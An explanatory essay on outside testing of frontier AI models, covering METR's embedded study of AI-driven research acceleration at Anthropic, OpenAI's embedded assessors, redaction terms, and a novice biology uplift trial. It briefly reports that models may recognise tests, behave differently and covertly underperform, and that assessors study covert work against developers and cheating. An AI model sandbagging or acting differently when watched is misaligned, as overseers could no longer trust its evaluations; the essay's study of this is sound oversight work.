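The model may change after outside testers finish. Google's unnamed testers, for example, worked on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even testing the final version is not enough, because severe risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

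Apollo Research also lists "evaluation awareness" among the limitations. Models may recognise that they are in a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. They may also perform below their real ability without any sign of it, which makes any reported score less certain. An outside tester who sees only a model's answers has the same difficulty as the developer. Testers are more likely to notice the problem if they have records from training and internal use, which outsiders can see only with the company's permission.

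### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Anthropic said it was not simply publishing the evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

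On November 5, METR published an example of what such access can reveal. It had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, an ability covered by one of the thresholds in the company's safety framework. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They had started in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement.

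The public version of Anthropic's August risk report had already stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

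| Source | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report | Less than 2 times |
| Anthropic, private report | Just below 2 times, but plausibly more |
| METR, from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 times |
| METR, from its own analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

The central figures barely differ, and 1.97 is less than two, but the public version left out the uncertainty. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

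METR's own estimate is also uncertain. It compares progress since October 2025 with progress over the previous year and a half, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, so the answer depends partly on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI.

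In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a conclusion no outsider could have reached from the public report alone.

Readers can't fully check an outside assessment when the developer redacts its evidence. In its main report on the research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items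 include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic also kept some control over the scope. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR never reached a conclusion about the split.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

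A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of OpenAI's description of their tasks. Two of the organisations have also published their own terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
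| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Checking whether a model reached High or Critical in biology or cybersecurity is not one of these tasks. OpenAI wrote that the initial work focuses on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. The programme so far therefore does little to help a reader who doubts the biology verdict for GPT-6.2, though an assessor might discover that a model had been underperforming in tests.

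Goodfire's role also differs from an auditor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

Critics objected that the assessors' access fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. This matters because an assessor can request only documents it has some reason to think exist.

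OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Who controls publication and redaction

Gray Swan publishes its own results on released models. When an outside organisation has special access, it normally writes the report, but the developer has some control over the evidence in it.

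| Arrangement | What the developer can keep out | What the outside group can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's assessments | Confidential business information | Whether redactions materially affect its conclusions |
| METR's acceleration study at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions | How the redactions limit its conclusions |
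| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the published conclusions under its new arrangement with METR. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SecureBio and Apollo Research state that a developer cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

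Under an extra restriction, Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls rights of this kind "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the agreement.

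The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important restriction in the table. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team will have access to at least one such model, but the team's public report can discuss only released ones. If the unreleased model behaves worst, the public will not learn that from the report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone with authority over the company will see them. Transluce can also complain directly to that committee about access or redactions.

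These terms protect an outsider's conclusions better than its evidence, so readers will probably get a verdict without the supporting evidence, though from a more independent source. That is still an improvement, because METR had less reason than Anthropic to play down a crossed threshold, and its list of missing evidence resembles a specific attestation. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and that developers seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. A private audit does little about either problem. Even an auditor with full access has to interpret a threshold that isn't clearly defined.

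Outside evaluations can be published without heavy redaction. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the cases it noted. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission therefore has some reason to go easy on it, even if, like METR and Transluce, it takes no payment for this work.

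### A laboratory trial with novices

All these checks could confirm a model's biology scores without showing whether the model would help anyone make a weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type commonly used in gene therapy. The design closely matches the Panoplia Laboratories trial that Google cited for Gemini 3 Pro, and the two may be the same study.

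The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

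| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | No |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | No, but close |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | Yes |

The AI group did progress further. A larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

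The participants used models with strong results in their makers' cards, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, without the filters that block dangerous answers. These models had matched or beaten experts on virology questions, but novices who used them were not significantly more likely to finish the core tasks. The result gives some retrospective support to OpenAI's distinction between helping experts and helping novices, which the o3 card left largely unexplained. It can't confirm the verdict on o3, because participants could switch between models.

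Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that benchmark questions are written by experts in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone. The second explanation is that participants did not use the models as well as they could have. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

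In Anthropic's uplift trial, novices with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group on written plans, but the best estimate for physical tasks here is only 1.4. The trials used different participants and measured different things, so the ratio between those numbers means little. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a better plan brings an equal increase in the ability to carry it out.

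The trial found no significant difference, but its results are compatible both with AI reducing the completion rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower in both groups. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

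The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't require participants to join the steps into one continuous project. Its results are therefore a poor estimate of how many novices could produce a virus by themselves, with or without AI.

The age of the models is a more serious limit. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. The models' poor analysis of sequences was the AI group's main obstacle in assembling DNA, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro was significantly better than its predecessors at planning genetic experiments. Anthropic now treats its most capable models as having reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training. The trial can't show whether that is right, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case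 for frontier models.

A new trial could test current models, but newer ones would probably be released before its results were published, as happened last time. That trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, three months after Google released Gemini 3 Pro.
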